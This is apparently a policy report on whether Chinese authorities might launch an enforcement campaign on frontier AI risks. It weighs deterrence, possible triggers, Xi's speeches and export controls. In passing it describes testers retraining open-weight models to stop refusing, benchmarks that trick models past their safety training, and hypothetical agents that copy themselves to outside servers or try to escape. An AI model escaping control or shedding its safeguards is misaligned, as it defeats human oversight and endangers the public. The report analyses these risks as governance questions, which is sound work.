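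The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test frontier models itself, but some of its members do. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* that CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had all evaluated models. Some of these evaluations tested whether a model could help users make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests was not always clear.

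In July 2026 another centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build a state safety benchmark. Chen reports that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. The national content-security standard also has 31 risks in five groups, so the centre has probably borrowed that list. If so, the benchmark will not cover biological weapons or loss of control. But the centre also plans automated stress tests and attempts to trick models into ignoring their safety training, and these methods could be useful for catastrophic risks. Inviting companies to help design the test should make it more practical, but also gives them a chance to keep out questions their models would fail.

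### Access and legal powers

None of these testers has a known legal right to enter a company, demand an unreleased model or punish a developer for a bad result. They depend on developers' cooperation or on a regulator with its own powers. The CAC could probably use its control of filings to press a developer into giving CAICT a copy of a model before launch, even without a rule requiring it.

Open weights make the testers' work much easier. They can download a model without asking anyone, train it to stop refusing requests and then measure what information it can provide. The 15 coding models CAICT tested were all open-source. But by the time testers can download a model, everyone else can too. If a developer offers a model only through its website, testers can question it only with its filters on. They can't examine a model that the company uses only internally unless the company gives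 them access.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the law to let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or use of AI that poses an extreme risk. That power would be far stronger than any the CAC used in the Qinglang campaigns, but officials would still need a reliable test of whether an AI poses an extreme risk.

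### A worked example of deterrence

A simple calculation shows why a campaign could work well against unfiled models and poorly against skipped evaluations. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will obey a rule if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than what it gains by breaking the rule:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from early release*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company would gain 10 million yuan by launching a model two months early, but would lose 40 million yuan if regulators caught it, mostly because they would suspend its service. The company would then obey only if the chance of being caught were above 25 percent, because 25 percent of 40 million is 10 million.

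| Case | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Gain | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiled model, normal times | 10% | 4 million yuan | 10 million yuan | Launches without filing |
| Unfiled model, campaign | 90% | 36 million yuan | 10 million yuan | Files first |
| Skipped evaluation, normal times | 2% | 0.8 million yuan | 10 million yuan | Skips the test |
| Skipped evaluation, campaign | 5% | 2 million yuan | 10 million yuan | Skips the test |

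During the campaign, app stores and local officials compare every service with the CAC's list, so the chance of finding an unfiled model rises from 10 to 90 percent. The same officials also visit the company's offices and ask about biological risks, but they don't know which records to request or how to judge them. The chance of discovering a skipped test therefore rises only from 2 to 5 percent. Although this more than doubles the risk of being caught, the company is still better off skipping the test.

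Officials could try a larger penalty, but at a 5 percent chance of detection it would have to exceed 200 million yuan. The market regulator fined Alibaba far more than that in 2021, but under an antitrust law. No law today allows a fine for skipping a biological evaluation, so better detection would not raise the expected fine. The company would have to fear something else, such as a long delay to its next filing.

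Better inspection would be cheaper. Suppose a new rule made developers keep detailed records of their tests, and specialists audited three in ten releases closely enough to notice a missing test. The expected penalty would be 12 million yuan, more than the company would gain by skipping the test, so it would run the test. China has only a dozen or so frontier developers, so this might take a few dozen specialists. A campaign could help fund the audits and borrow specialists from CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory, but it couldn't train many new ones in four months.

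The example simplifies how companies decide. Some would test a model anyway because they fear an accident, and many would rather not annoy the CAC even if the odds were in their favour. It also assumes that a company either runs a test or doesn't. If the CAC demanded a test report with every filing, a missing report would be as easy to spot as a missing filing, and hardly any developer would risk leaving it out. A developer in a hurry could instead submit a report on an easy test that it knew the model would pass. To catch that, someone would have to run a harder test on the same model, with its filters off, and know enough biology to understand the answers.

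## What would start a campaign

A few dozen specialists might be enough to audit every frontier developer in China. Officials could have assembled them at any time in 2026 but didn't, which suggests that no senior leader had yet seen a good enough reason to order the audits.

### Four conditions

Chinese leaders order campaigns against only some of the dangers they hear about, and large campaigns have usually followed when four conditions were met. First, the leadership sees a threat to something it cares about, such as public order, the economy or the Party's hold on power. Second, officials can name a culprit, because a campaign needs firms to inspect and people to punish. Third, some agency has the staff, the powers and the desire to take the lead. Fourth, that agency has a rule to enforce, or at least a slogan from the leadership that lets it apply its existing rules more broadly.

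The platform crackdown met all four. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators shortly before Ant Group was due to list. The regulators already saw Ant's lending as a financial risk, and Ma had made his company an obvious target. In December the Politburo supplied a slogan by promising to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". Ma's speech affected the timing of the crackdown, but the worries behind it were older. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, points out in a May 2026 interview with the ChinaTalk newsletter, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, that people often use the speech as shorthand for a much wider drive against financial, social and political risks.

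The table applies the conditions to four events that could plausibly start a campaign on frontier AI. The entries are inferences, since none of these events has yet led to a campaign.

| Possible trigger | Threat to something leaders value | Culprit within reach | Agency ready to act | Rule or slogan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Chinese infrastructure with a Chinese open-weight model | Yes | The attacker, the network's operator, perhaps the developer | Police and CAC | Strong for attackers and operators, weak for developers |
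| Loss-of-control incident | Yes, if the harm is visible | The developer or the user | Several, with no clear leader | Xi's words, but no specific rule |
| Capability jump abroad | Yes | None in China | Commerce ministry, for exports | Export controls |
| Agreement with the United States | Depends on the promise | Whoever breaks it | Depends on the promise | Only after Beijing writes a domestic rule |

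The conditions are a rough guide, since the CAC runs Qinglang campaigns every year without waiting for a disaster. It could add dangerous-capability tests to next spring's targets, but companies would probably take an item on an annual list less seriously than a campaign that followed many deaths.

### A chemical explosion and two gene-edited babies

On 21 March 2019, chemical waste exploded at the Tianjiayi plant in Xiangshui county, Jiangsu province, killing 78 people and injuring hundreds. Xi Jinping sent instructions on the rescue and the investigation. Within days the Ministry of Emergency Management told local governments across the country to check their chemical plants, and two weeks after the blast the city government decided to close the whole industrial park. Jiangsu officials drafted a plan to cut the province's chemical producers to fewer than 1,000 by 2022. In April 2020 the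 central government began a three-year national drive on workplace safety.

Officials could move this fast because they did not need a new law. Tianjiayi had stored dangerous waste illegally for years, and inspectors had listed 13 safety problems at the plant in 2018. The ministry had a nationwide network of local safety officials, and thousands of other plants might have been breaking the same rules. The State Council's investigators found that consultants who assessed the plant had issued false reports. Letting AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators could carry a similar risk.

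In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, and the government stopped his work. Ministry guidelines from 2003 already banned such experiments but contained no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

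China responded mainly with new laws. The Civil Code of 2020 limited medical research with human genes and embryos, and from March 2021 the Criminal Law made it an offence to implant edited embryos. The government also set up a national ethics committee for science and technology, which is part of the same wider system as the AI ethics review rules of April 2026.

He Jiankui's experiment embarrassed China internationally, so the leadership certainly cared. But a campaign would have had little to target, because he had only a few known collaborators and there was no large group of clinics to inspect for the same offence. An AI disaster would therefore be much more likely to start a campaign if officials blamed a weakness that all the developers shared rather than one reckless company. A model that caused harm because its developer had skipped a biological evaluation would probably point to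 a shared weakness, since few Chinese developers have published such tests.

Frontier AI is legally closer to gene editing in 2018 than to chemical safety in 2019, because the documents that cover it are mostly guidelines without penalties. The new criminal offence for gene editing took more than two years to introduce. AI companies might release several generations of models in that time, so officials would be more tempted to start a campaign first and write the rules while it ran, as they did in the 2019 app campaign.

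The two cases also became public in different ways. Nobody could hide the explosion, but an American magazine was first to report the story of the babies. Detection by foreigners also led China to start its campaign against CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer.

### Xi's speech and its readers

The slogan for an AI campaign may already exist. On 8 July 2026 Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets the phrase as a shift from saying AI might go wrong to saying it is going wrong. Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never before attended in person.

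That speech, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), makes four recommendations to all countries. The first includes encouraging open source. The second is to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end, Xi remarks on AI's "staggering speed" and calls on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

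In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment finds the ending of the speech significantly stronger than the usual official language. Just before it, Xi quotes an old saying that a wise person adapts to changes. Sheehan tentatively takes this as a hint that the leadership will change its current plan if the technology changes enough.

Sheehan also warns against reading too much into the speech. In Chinese policy documents, "loss of control" can mean that people lose control of AI, but writers have also used it for malfunctioning industrial machinery. "Controllable" once mainly meant that the Chinese state controlled the technology it depended on. TC260's emergency guidelines deal mostly with harmful content, although "emergency response" sounds like preparation for a catastrophe.

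Other specialists disagreed about what would follow. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments published by a Stanford University project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the speech Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She thinks it probably refers to AI systems running amok, but sees no clear sign that the leadership shares international safety researchers' worries about AI with the wrong goals. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" as Chinese models approach the frontier, and leaves open whether Beijing mainly wants to look responsible to other countries.

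*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is the most sceptical account, and was written by people who attended the conference. It describes conversations with contacts close to China's regulators, for whom "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin concludes that proposals focused on loss of control are unlikely to make much progress, and that proposals targeting criminals who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks have a better chance. But the same collection quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

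Whether a campaign starts may depend less on what Xi privately meant than on how officials can use his words. Sheehan notes that people throughout the Chinese system will cite them to advance their own goals, in everything from regulatory fights to grant applications. An agency that wanted to inspect frontier developers could now quote Xi on loss of control, while a ministry that wanted to protect those developers could quote what he said about open source in the same speech.

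### The security minister and the CAC

In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the CAC's journal. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted to quickly build a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen's ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police, so his support would matter a lot in a campaign.

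His list of dangers gives a better idea of what such a campaign might target. Chen described six major risks, beginning with the threat that people using AI to mass-produce rumours pose to political and ideological security, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He then turned to cyberattacks, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what attackers can do. The other risks included espionage, American technology controls and military uses of AI.

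The culprits in this account are mostly foreign, though Chen did not accuse anyone of using either American model against China. His criticism of "closed-source ecosystems" lends little support to making Chinese developers keep their weights private. The article could justify a campaign to protect Chinese networks from American AI at least as well as one to restrain DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Chen also writes for this journal regularly. Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, describes an article from the previous September in which Chen blamed foreign attempts to hold back China's cyber industry. Liu Zhen's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure* covers an even earlier one, in which he called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. So his attention to particular frontier models in September 2026 is more informative than the appearance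 of an article that month, which was not in itself a signal.

A day after Chen's article appeared, the CAC released Framework 3.0, which treats loss of control as a core risk. The framework already explicitly covered nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which was written before the new version. CAC bodies have therefore warned publicly about the worst dangers, in some cases for years, without starting a campaign on any of them. A future campaign can draw on the language of these warnings, but they are poor evidence that one is coming.

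### Mythos as a test of a foreign breakthrough

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 was close to a natural test of whether a jump in AI capabilities abroad would start a campaign. Within weeks, the Chinese-language Global Times described the model's ability to find security flaws as a double-edged sword that could greatly lower the skill needed for a cyberattack. The newspaper called China one of the countries that suffer most from such attacks and said in its headline that China had a new solution to offer.

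Officials' reactions to Mythos varied. In the May interview with ChinaTalk, Sheehan relayed accounts from people who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some said officials saw Mythos as another cyber problem of a kind they already knew how to handle. Others said officials seemed shaken and wanted to talk about it.

The commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai became public in July. The options went as far as barring the public release of the most advanced models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, interprets the talks as a sign of growing concern about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. It compares the talks with controls that the United States placed on Anthropic's newest products in June and later removed. Arcesati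 is less sure and thinks Beijing may have worried more about valuable know-how leaking abroad.

In the same month, leaders of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin offers three explanations: the laboratories had not heard about the plans, officials disagreed, or officials were considering a narrower restriction than a general move to closed weights.

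The October draft of the export controls fits the narrower plan. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to stop the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. But the draft leaves out technology that is already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

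As far as the public record shows, Chinese authorities did not launch a campaign against developers in response to Mythos. The CAC announced its 2026 Qinglang campaign on AI about three weeks after Mythos appeared, but the agency had run a similar campaign the year before, so Mythos probably did not cause it.

The missing condition for a campaign was a culprit that Chinese regulators could act against. Anthropic, which developed Mythos, is an American company that Chinese inspectors can't visit, and no Chinese developer had yet done anything comparable. A foreign breakthrough can also make a campaign less likely. AsiaOne reports that Mythos led Chinese companies to seek their own versions, and a government that wants to catch up has a reason not to restrict them.

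Gewirtz still thinks a broad crackdown on AI will come, because officials governed the internet giants mainly through censorship until they recognised other risks. Sheehan divides that history into three phases, in which the state first controls what people can say, then uses the technology for growth, and then deals with wider social effects. Sheehan thinks AI had reached the start of the third phase by May 2026. Rules on AI companions fit that phase because they deal with addiction and harm to children. The pattern doesn't indicate when a campaign on catastrophic risk would begin, and officials could spend years on jobs and children first.

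### Webster on why open releases continue

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, asked in August 2026 why Beijing had not stopped companies from publishing the weights of their best models. Webster argues that officials will step in only when security risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of openness. Webster offers several hypotheses about what might make the risks outweigh the benefits, based on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

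Webster doubts that dissent would trigger a campaign, though many people expect it to because a downloaded model could help opponents of the Party organise. Chinese internet users must verify their identity several times before they can reach a large audience, and the platforms monitor what they write. Developers also train the models to follow some political restrictions. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and a dissident who had that hardware would still need a monitored platform to spread the results. Webster adds that discontent strong enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the Party with or without AI.

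Chen's article puts political security first, which seems to point the other way. The point about hardware is also weaker for propaganda than for hacking, because a small, cheap model can write convincing rumours. But the rumours must still appear on platforms that officials control. The CAC already removes such posts and closes accounts, so a scare about dissent would more likely produce another content campaign than tests for dangerous capabilities.

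Webster takes cyberattacks more seriously. The American and British governments found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and Beijing still allowed its release. One reason may be that China was already vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers, so a better model changes an existing threat. Another may be that a model needs a capable user. When Anthropic used Mythos to find old software flaws, it also had a team of security experts and enormous computing power. Openly releasing a Chinese model would make a large difference only to attackers who had the skill, hardware and motive but not the model. A Zhipu engineer similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people can't run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which can, has better ones.

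This argument may be losing force. Martin describes an Anthropic threat report about a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to discover several unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group needed little hardware of its own because it used a closed model on Anthropic's computers, but the case suggests that attackers may need less expertise than Webster assumes. Z.ai's cyberattack results for GLM-5.3, published soon after Webster wrote, weaken the argument further.

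Webster suggests that a proof of concept involving biological or chemical weapons, ideally in a laboratory, could get the leaders' attention. They might then order developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train models to refuse certain requests, and decide that this was enough for China without banning open weights.

Chinese officials have been fairly sceptical of this danger so far. Sheehan suggested to ChinaTalk that they feel less exposed than Americans to foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed because Xi's Party plans obsessively for worst cases. He thought officials had assumed that AI added little to the weapons people could already make. A convincing experiment could change their minds quickly if Gewirtz is right, but if Sheehan is right, they might accept the result and still see the danger mainly as America's problem.

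Webster's last hypothesis is that China benefits from following the United States. Chinese experts expected the Americans to meet any extraordinary danger first because the best American models are ahead. Beijing could then learn from the American response and block the next Chinese release if necessary. This works less well for any skill in which Chinese models have already caught up. It also fails if researchers discover a danger only after a model has been in use for months, because a Chinese equivalent may already be public by then. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), thinks China may come to judge open models with the abilities of Mythos too dangerous to release.

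Webster also questions the habit of asking when Beijing will crack down, and compares it to the decades American scholars spent asking when China would become a democracy. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about any prediction of a campaign, though crackdowns on technology companies, unlike a transition to democracy, have happened in China before.

### An attack with a Chinese model

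Suppose criminals download a Chinese open-weight model, retrain it to ignore its safeguards and use it to shut down hospital computers in several provinces. Of the four triggers, this would probably be the most likely to lead to some kind of campaign. The harm would be public, the police would have a crime to investigate, and the leadership would want to hold someone responsible.

However, the first target would be the operators of important networks, not the developer. The Cybersecurity Law already requires hospitals, banks and power companies to protect their networks, and the Ministry of Public Security has run national attack-and-defence exercises for years. Within days, officials could order every important network to be inspected and known flaws to be repaired. They might also attribute the attack to a foreign power, especially if the evidence was unclear, which would leave even less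 reason to blame a Chinese company.

Investigators would also have to show which model the attackers used. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer has no record of what they ask it. The police might find the model's files on a seized machine, or they might never learn which model was used.

If they did identify the model, its developer's own documents could show that the company had measured the model's hacking skills and published the weights anyway, which would be clear evidence that it knew of the danger. A company that had tested nothing could say it had no idea, so a campaign would have to treat missing tests at least as harshly as bad results to avoid rewarding companies for not testing.

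Webster mentions another reason Beijing might act against a developer. If people around the world blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, China could face recriminations like those that followed the Covid pandemic. An attack on foreign hospitals could then matter to the leadership almost as much as one at home. Officials would also find it harder to play down, because foreign investigators would publish their findings.

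### A loss-of-control incident

Chinese developers and users have already had minor incidents of this kind, with the OpenClaw agent and MiniMax's M4. Neither is known to have led to a campaign against developers. Near misses without victims seem insufficient to trigger a campaign, at least while the company can say that it found and fixed the problem.

An agent that spread to outside servers and interrupted payments across a city would be much harder to ignore. Officials could cite a phrase from Xi's speech to justify a campaign, but it isn't clear who would lead it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States: the people who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the authority to give orders, which rests with agencies that mostly don't know how to test them. In China, the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC and the security ministries all have some claim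 to oversee frontier AI, and Beijing has not clearly put anyone in charge of evaluating its risks. After the Xiangshui explosion, by contrast, it was clear which ministry was responsible for workplace safety.

A leading group chaired by a senior official could settle such a dispute quickly. Until it did, each agency would probably stick to its usual work. The CAC might check filings and the police might look for hackers, while no agency checked whether the developer had tested the agent's ability to copy itself.

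Companies could also keep an incident secret. Outsiders would notice an explosion, but a developer may be the only one to know that a model tried to escape from its computers. If its managers expect a report to set off a harsh campaign, they have a strong reason to say nothing. Officials could offer lighter treatment to companies that report early, as Chinese law already does for some administrative offences. Companies would be more likely to believe that offer if it were made before an accident than in the weeks after one, when people are angry.

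If an American model escaped and did serious damage in the United States, Chinese officials could also order a round of checks before anything similar happened in China. The reaction to Mythos suggests they would start by protecting Chinese networks.

### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after the US administration changed in 2025.

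Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two leaders agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Neither side published a detailed agenda. In September, the two governments set up the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to AsiaOne.

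Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. Voice of America reported Bessent as saying the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

The promises about nuclear and military decisions bind governments and their armed forces, so they give the CAC nothing to enforce against DeepSeek or Alibaba. But Beijing can use the incident channel to warn Washington about a runaway model only if it knows about the incident, and the model's developer will usually know first. To make the channel work, China would need to require companies to report such incidents and have a way to check that they did. The two governments have not published any agreement on what counts as an incident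 or how soon to report it.

Bessent's protocol would need the most enforcement if both governments took his words literally, because no developer can keep a model from criminals and terrorists once it has published the weights. China has not publicly accepted the literal reading, which would conflict with Xi's support for open source. A weaker protocol might only require developers to test models for hacking and biological skills before release, but this would still need the domestic rule that China lacks.

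If Beijing signed up to an international standard for testing AI models, a short campaign could be a practical way to make all its frontier developers run the tests for the first time. Graylin found unprompted support in Shanghai for such a standard, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In May, Sheehan had very low expectations of a grand bargain in which China and the United States promised restraint and phoned each other when something went wrong. The two governments have since set up a channel for such contact but have announced no mutual limits on developers. Sheehan preferred technical talks about how to test models, partly because Chinese laboratories' own tests for frontier risks were far behind American ones.

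A Chinese promise to Washington has led to enforcement before. In December 2018 Xi told Trump that China would control fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind many American overdose deaths, and from May 2019 China controlled all fentanyl-related drugs as a class. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply, although traffickers switched to sending ingredients through Mexico. Such enforcement can also depend heavily on diplomacy. In August 2022 Beijing suspended its cooperation with Washington on drugs after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

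## How long a campaign could hold against industrial policy

The Chinese government has promised to spread AI through the whole economy by 2030, so a campaign on frontier AI could end when another goal mattered more to Beijing, as its drug cooperation with Washington did. How long the campaign lasted would depend mostly on what officials demanded. A two-week wait before publishing a model's weights would do a developer little harm, but a cap on training could double China's gap with the leading American developers in about a year.

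### What a long campaign would cost

The State Council's AI Plus (人工智能+) plan, published in August 2025, calls for AI devices, agents and other applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It doesn't explain how to measure this rate, so officials have some room to declare success. If the rate rose evenly from 70 to 90 percent between those dates, it would gain a little under seven points a year, and a three-month standstill across the whole economy would set it back by less than two points. Holding back only frontier models should have a much smaller effect, because a factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts can do so with last year's model.

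The AI strategy in China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) centres on building up computing and other infrastructure at home and using AI across the economy, according to *China's AI Policies*, a survey of Chinese rules and institutions up to May 2026. The plan also sets a target for core digital industries, including AI, to make up 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030. A 2017 plan called for a core AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, or ten trillion with related industries. China could meet all these targets without having the world's best model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that the Chinese term "general AI" refers more to goals such as factory productivity than to systems that surpass people at everything.

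Local governments have their own money at stake. In March 2025 alone, state funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to invest about 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu. More public money is coming. ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that a national fund launched in December 2025 should mobilise over one trillion yuan for young technology companies, partly through regional funds. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their investors would immediately see any effect of a harsh inspection on the share price. The companies may also have little money in reserve. Zhipu lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million.

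### What China gains from open weights

A campaign that stopped developers from publishing weights would also limit how many people their models could reach. American export controls have kept the most powerful chips from Chinese developers since October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Developers need chips both to train a model and to answer users' questions. If a developer publishes the weights, users and cloud companies can run the model on their own chips, and it can reach far more people than the developer could serve itself. Many Chinese developers kept their models open to gain users, according to BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute.

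Chinese developers have gained users by releasing open weights. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. One speaker on a Trivium China podcast about the commerce ministry's talks called open weights "the whole reason" that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models had caught on abroad.

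Open weights attract users more than they earn revenue. They advertise a developer's paid service, but anyone else can run the same model and charge for it. The Strategist notes that a free release can make an obscure laboratory known and still lose it money, because the models are expensive to build. MiniMax earned over 70 percent of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of 2025, but mostly from consumer apps. A ban on publishing weights would therefore cost some developers less income than the download figures suggest, and might push customers towards their paid services.

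The government would lose more than developers from a ban on releasing open weights. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China get around the chip bans, support more domestic chipmakers and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Huawei, for example, can adapt its chips to a published model without the developer's permission. Officials responsible for chips and for foreign policy would both have reason to oppose a long ban, even if developers could tolerate it.

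### Schaefer on stability and the long run

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing is willing to accept some of these drawbacks. In a commentary on Xi's July 2026 speech, published on 25 July, Schaefer argues that Xi ranks stability ahead of near-term gains, and that Beijing cares more about AI's long-term development than about "a sprint race to build the most advanced frontier model". On this reading, the contest will take a decade, and its outcome will depend on whose technology developing countries use, who sets the rules and whose industries benefit most from AI. Schaefer thinks this explains China's stricter regulation, its willingness to slow model releases and its hard line on importing Nvidia chips.

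Beijing's turning away of chips is the strongest evidence, because it slows Chinese developers immediately. But it also helps Chinese chipmakers, so it shows that Beijing will give up some speed for self-reliance, and Beijing might not do the same for safety. The evidence on releases is weaker. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within days of the commentary, and Schaefer herself expects Beijing to press its advantage in open source for as long as it can.

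Leaders can also end a campaign out of concern for stability, as they did with the platform crackdown in 2022, when jobs were at risk. Frontier developers employ far fewer people than the platforms did. Alibaba had about 250,000 staff in 2022, while MiniMax had 385 in September 2025. If Schaefer is right, leaders could tolerate a campaign that set DeepSeek back a few places in the rankings, but would probably lose patience once it kept AI out of factories and hospitals.

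### Where safety and industrial policy agree

A rule that keeps valuable technology out of foreign hands serves both safety and industrial policy. The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 would do this for some AI. They list 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 at all and would need a licence to export the other 26.

To prevent misuse in cyberattacks, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating self-modifying malware and require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of security flaws. The commerce ministry also gives keeping AI under human control as a reason in its published answers to journalists.

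A developer would also need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang applied these thresholds to four models.

| Model | Threshold it crosses | Are the weights public? | Effect of the draft |
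|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Size, with 2.8 trillion parameters | Yes | Published version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Size, with over 2 trillion | Yes | Published version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten ranking, with 1.6 trillion | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Size, with over 2 trillion | No | Licence needed to transfer it abroad |

The draft does not restrict weights that are already public. It would cover future open releases of restricted models, but the ministry promises automatic licences for them and describes the process as 即报即出, roughly "report it and export it". 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also highlights these two exemptions. The draft would mainly burden companies that want to install unpublished models on servers abroad that they do not control.

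Models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive national data) are probably the one exception for open releases, because the draft would ban their export. A lawyer quoted in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian, explains that companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies but can't export banned ones. A developer presumably couldn't publish the weights of such a model either.

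The draft does a poor job of identifying dangerous models. A small model trained to design viruses might cross none of the three thresholds for large models, while a huge model that mostly writes advertisements would cross one. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the ministries proposed limits on technology for finding security flaws while people could download GLM-5.3, which is very good at finding them. The proposed export controls also do nothing about misuse inside China.

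Still, officials can keep up pressure for a long time when security and industrial goals align. The AI agent company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. According to Nanfengchuang, several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, the NDRC prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Officials held their position for about eight months even though it cost investors a great deal of money. But they were trying to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control, which no industrial ministry had reason to oppose.

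The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the export draft as a sign that Beijing could shut off the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. A campaign could use the same licensing system, since the ministries would only have to stop granting licences automatically.

### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a useful comparison because it also targeted computing that people could hide. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make enormous numbers of guesses to try to win new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses the whole network makes per second.

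On 21 May 2021 the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. The leadership worried about financial risk, and mining used a lot of electricity while provinces were struggling to meet energy targets. Inner Mongolia had already begun closing its mines. Xinjiang, Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan followed in June, and Sichuan gave power companies only days to cut off 26 suspected mines. In September the NDRC and ten other bodies issued a national notice against mining, and around the end of the year the NDRC added mining to its list of industries to eliminate.

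The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 44 percent in May 2021 to zero in July. In September, within four months of the order, it jumped back to about 22 percent, half its earlier level. It was 21 percent in January 2022.

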